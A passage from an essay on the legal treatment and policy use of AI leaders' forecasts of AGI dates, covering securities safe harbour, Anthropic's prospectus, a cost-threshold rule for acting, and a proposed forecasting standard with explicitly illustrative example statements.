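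Courts treat company goals similarly. Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of A Putative Securities Class Action* describes an earlier suit over delays in Tesla's car production, which investors lost in 2021. Tesla had said it was on track to meet a production target, and the judges held that this was also a forward-looking statement. A listed company that promised an automated AI researcher by March 2028 could probably rely on the same reasoning.

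None of these judges had to decide whether anyone should believe Musk's next date. An executive can be sincerely wrong every year for a decade without breaking the law, so winning in court doesn't show that someone is a good forecaster. Musk isn't a perfect comparison for the AI leaders, though. For years his date for full self-driving moved back about a year every year, whereas the middle of Amodei's window moved back 11 months over 19 months. The AI leaders have also been right, or at least not clearly wrong, about several capabilities.

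### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's prospectus had no safe harbour because it was for an IPO. If it contained a false statement that mattered to investors, people who bought the shares could sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The SEC doesn't vouch for such documents, and Anthropic notes on the cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

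Anthropic was careful about the pace of AI, giving investors no rate or date in either of the two passages quoted here. In the first, quoted by Nolan, it said that its models were doing more and more of its research and writing "a large and growing share" of its code. In the second, quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, it said that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

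Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had written more bluntly that companies had to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", and that AI was already advancing drastically faster. Disappointed investors might argue that the prospectus presented as a possibility something Amodei thought was already happening. Courts have sometimes accepted such arguments, but this case would be hard to win because Amodei had published his worries.

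The risk factors in the prospectus run to about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's, by Mills's count. Specific warnings can help a company in court even without the statutory safe harbour. But the risk factors list many things that could happen and give very little idea of how likely Anthropic thinks they are.

The rules for Amodei's forecasts will be looser once he heads a listed company, even though his forecasts will then be able to move its share price. If he tells analysts in the spring of 2027 that powerful AI is a year away, the safe harbour will probably protect him so long as he labels the remark as a forecast and points to adequate warnings. A remark made very close to the share sale might still count as connected with it.

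### How much proof before acting?

People who have to act on a forecast should start with the cost of acting, since some precautions are worth taking even if the forecaster is probably wrong. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* should AGI arrive by a certain date, it is worth taking when the probability of arrival by then is above *C*/*L*. For a government that could spend $1 billion on plans that would save $20 billion if powerful AI came by July 2027, the threshold is 5%. Redwood Research's 6% estimate and the 50% it attributed to Anthropic are both above that, so the government can justify the plans without deciding who is right.

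If the plans cost $5 billion, the threshold rises to 25% and the disagreement starts to matter. The government should then seek evidence from people with no commercial interest in AI. It should seek even more of this evidence if the measure would benefit the forecaster's own company, as a subsidy or controls on a competitor's chips would.

This is compatible with being quite sceptical about the dates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Barfield that AGI deserved serious thought even if Altman and Amodei were too optimistic. He pointed out that people would put some time into planning if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. He is right, but a reason to spend some time planning doesn't justify every policy proposed in AGI's name.

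### A standard that leaders could meet

Under a workable standard, a leader would state the capability, the test, the probability and the date together. He would also say what would void the forecast, disclose his interests and name an outside judge. He would keep a public log of old forecasts, with a reason for each change. Such a log would have shown that Amodei changed his forecast window in his January 2026 essay, which he did without saying so.

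It is hard to find someone to judge a forecast when the system is secret. Anthropic's outside evaluators may be part of the answer. Amodei promised them "ongoing, employee-like access", and they have since begun work. They could confirm that an unreleased model had passed a test without revealing how the model works. But their job is to check safety, and they might not want to judge forecasts as well. They also depend on the company for their access, so somebody else should choose the test.

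Nobody can make executives follow these rules, but interviewers can ask for whatever a forecast leaves out and report any refusal to answer. The three statements below show what the answers might look like. They are based on real forecasts, but the wording and every probability marked "illustrative" are invented.

In August 2026 Altman forecast that OpenAI would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of the year. To meet the standard, he might have said:

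> There is a 70% chance (illustrative) that by 31 December 2026 OpenAI will have an internal system that outperforms experienced professionals at most paid work done on a computer. Outside judges will choose 500 tasks, weight them by the wages paid for them, and compare the system's work with the professionals' without knowing which is which. They will report by 31 March 2027. The forecast is void if we pause training for more than six weeks in total. I run OpenAI, which needs investors' money.

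Unlike OpenAI's charter, this version leaves out physical work. Altman might prefer a different choice, but he would have to make one, and he could no longer settle the question by announcing the answer.

Hassabis's forecast of October 2026, two to three years, needs a probability for each end of the window:

> I think AGI has a 15% chance of arriving by the end of October 2028 and a 55% chance by the end of October 2029 (both illustrative). By AGI I mean a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. A national academy of sciences will choose 300 experts to spend two months with the system. It passes if they can't find a mental task that most adults can learn but it can't. In June I gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, and I explain the change in my log. I am chief scientist of Alphabet, which sells AI.

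The panel of experts is close to what Hassabis suggested to Lex Fridman in 2025. It wouldn't test for originality like Einstein's, so he might want to add a harder second test with a later forecast date. The explanation in the log would be the most interesting part.

Amodei needs the least help. In February 2026 he gave even odds of powerful AI within one to two years, or maybe one to three, and Amodei had set out in January what he meant by the term. Taking the longer of his two windows, he might have said:

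> There is a 50% chance of powerful AI by the end of February 2029, and a 35% chance (illustrative) by the end of February 2028. To test a system, leading scientists in ten fields will each set it a month of remote work. It passes if they judge its work better than a Nobel laureate's in at least seven fields, and if outside evaluators confirm that its developer could run a million copies. The forecast is void if governments or companies agree on a slowdown that delays new models by more than six months. I own shares in Anthropic.

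Only the 35% is invented; he gave the even odds himself. His next log entry would be his June 2026 forecast that powerful AI was likely if scaling continued for another year or two. He would have to put a number on "likely", and readers could see whether he had changed his mind since February or had only described the same belief more confidently.
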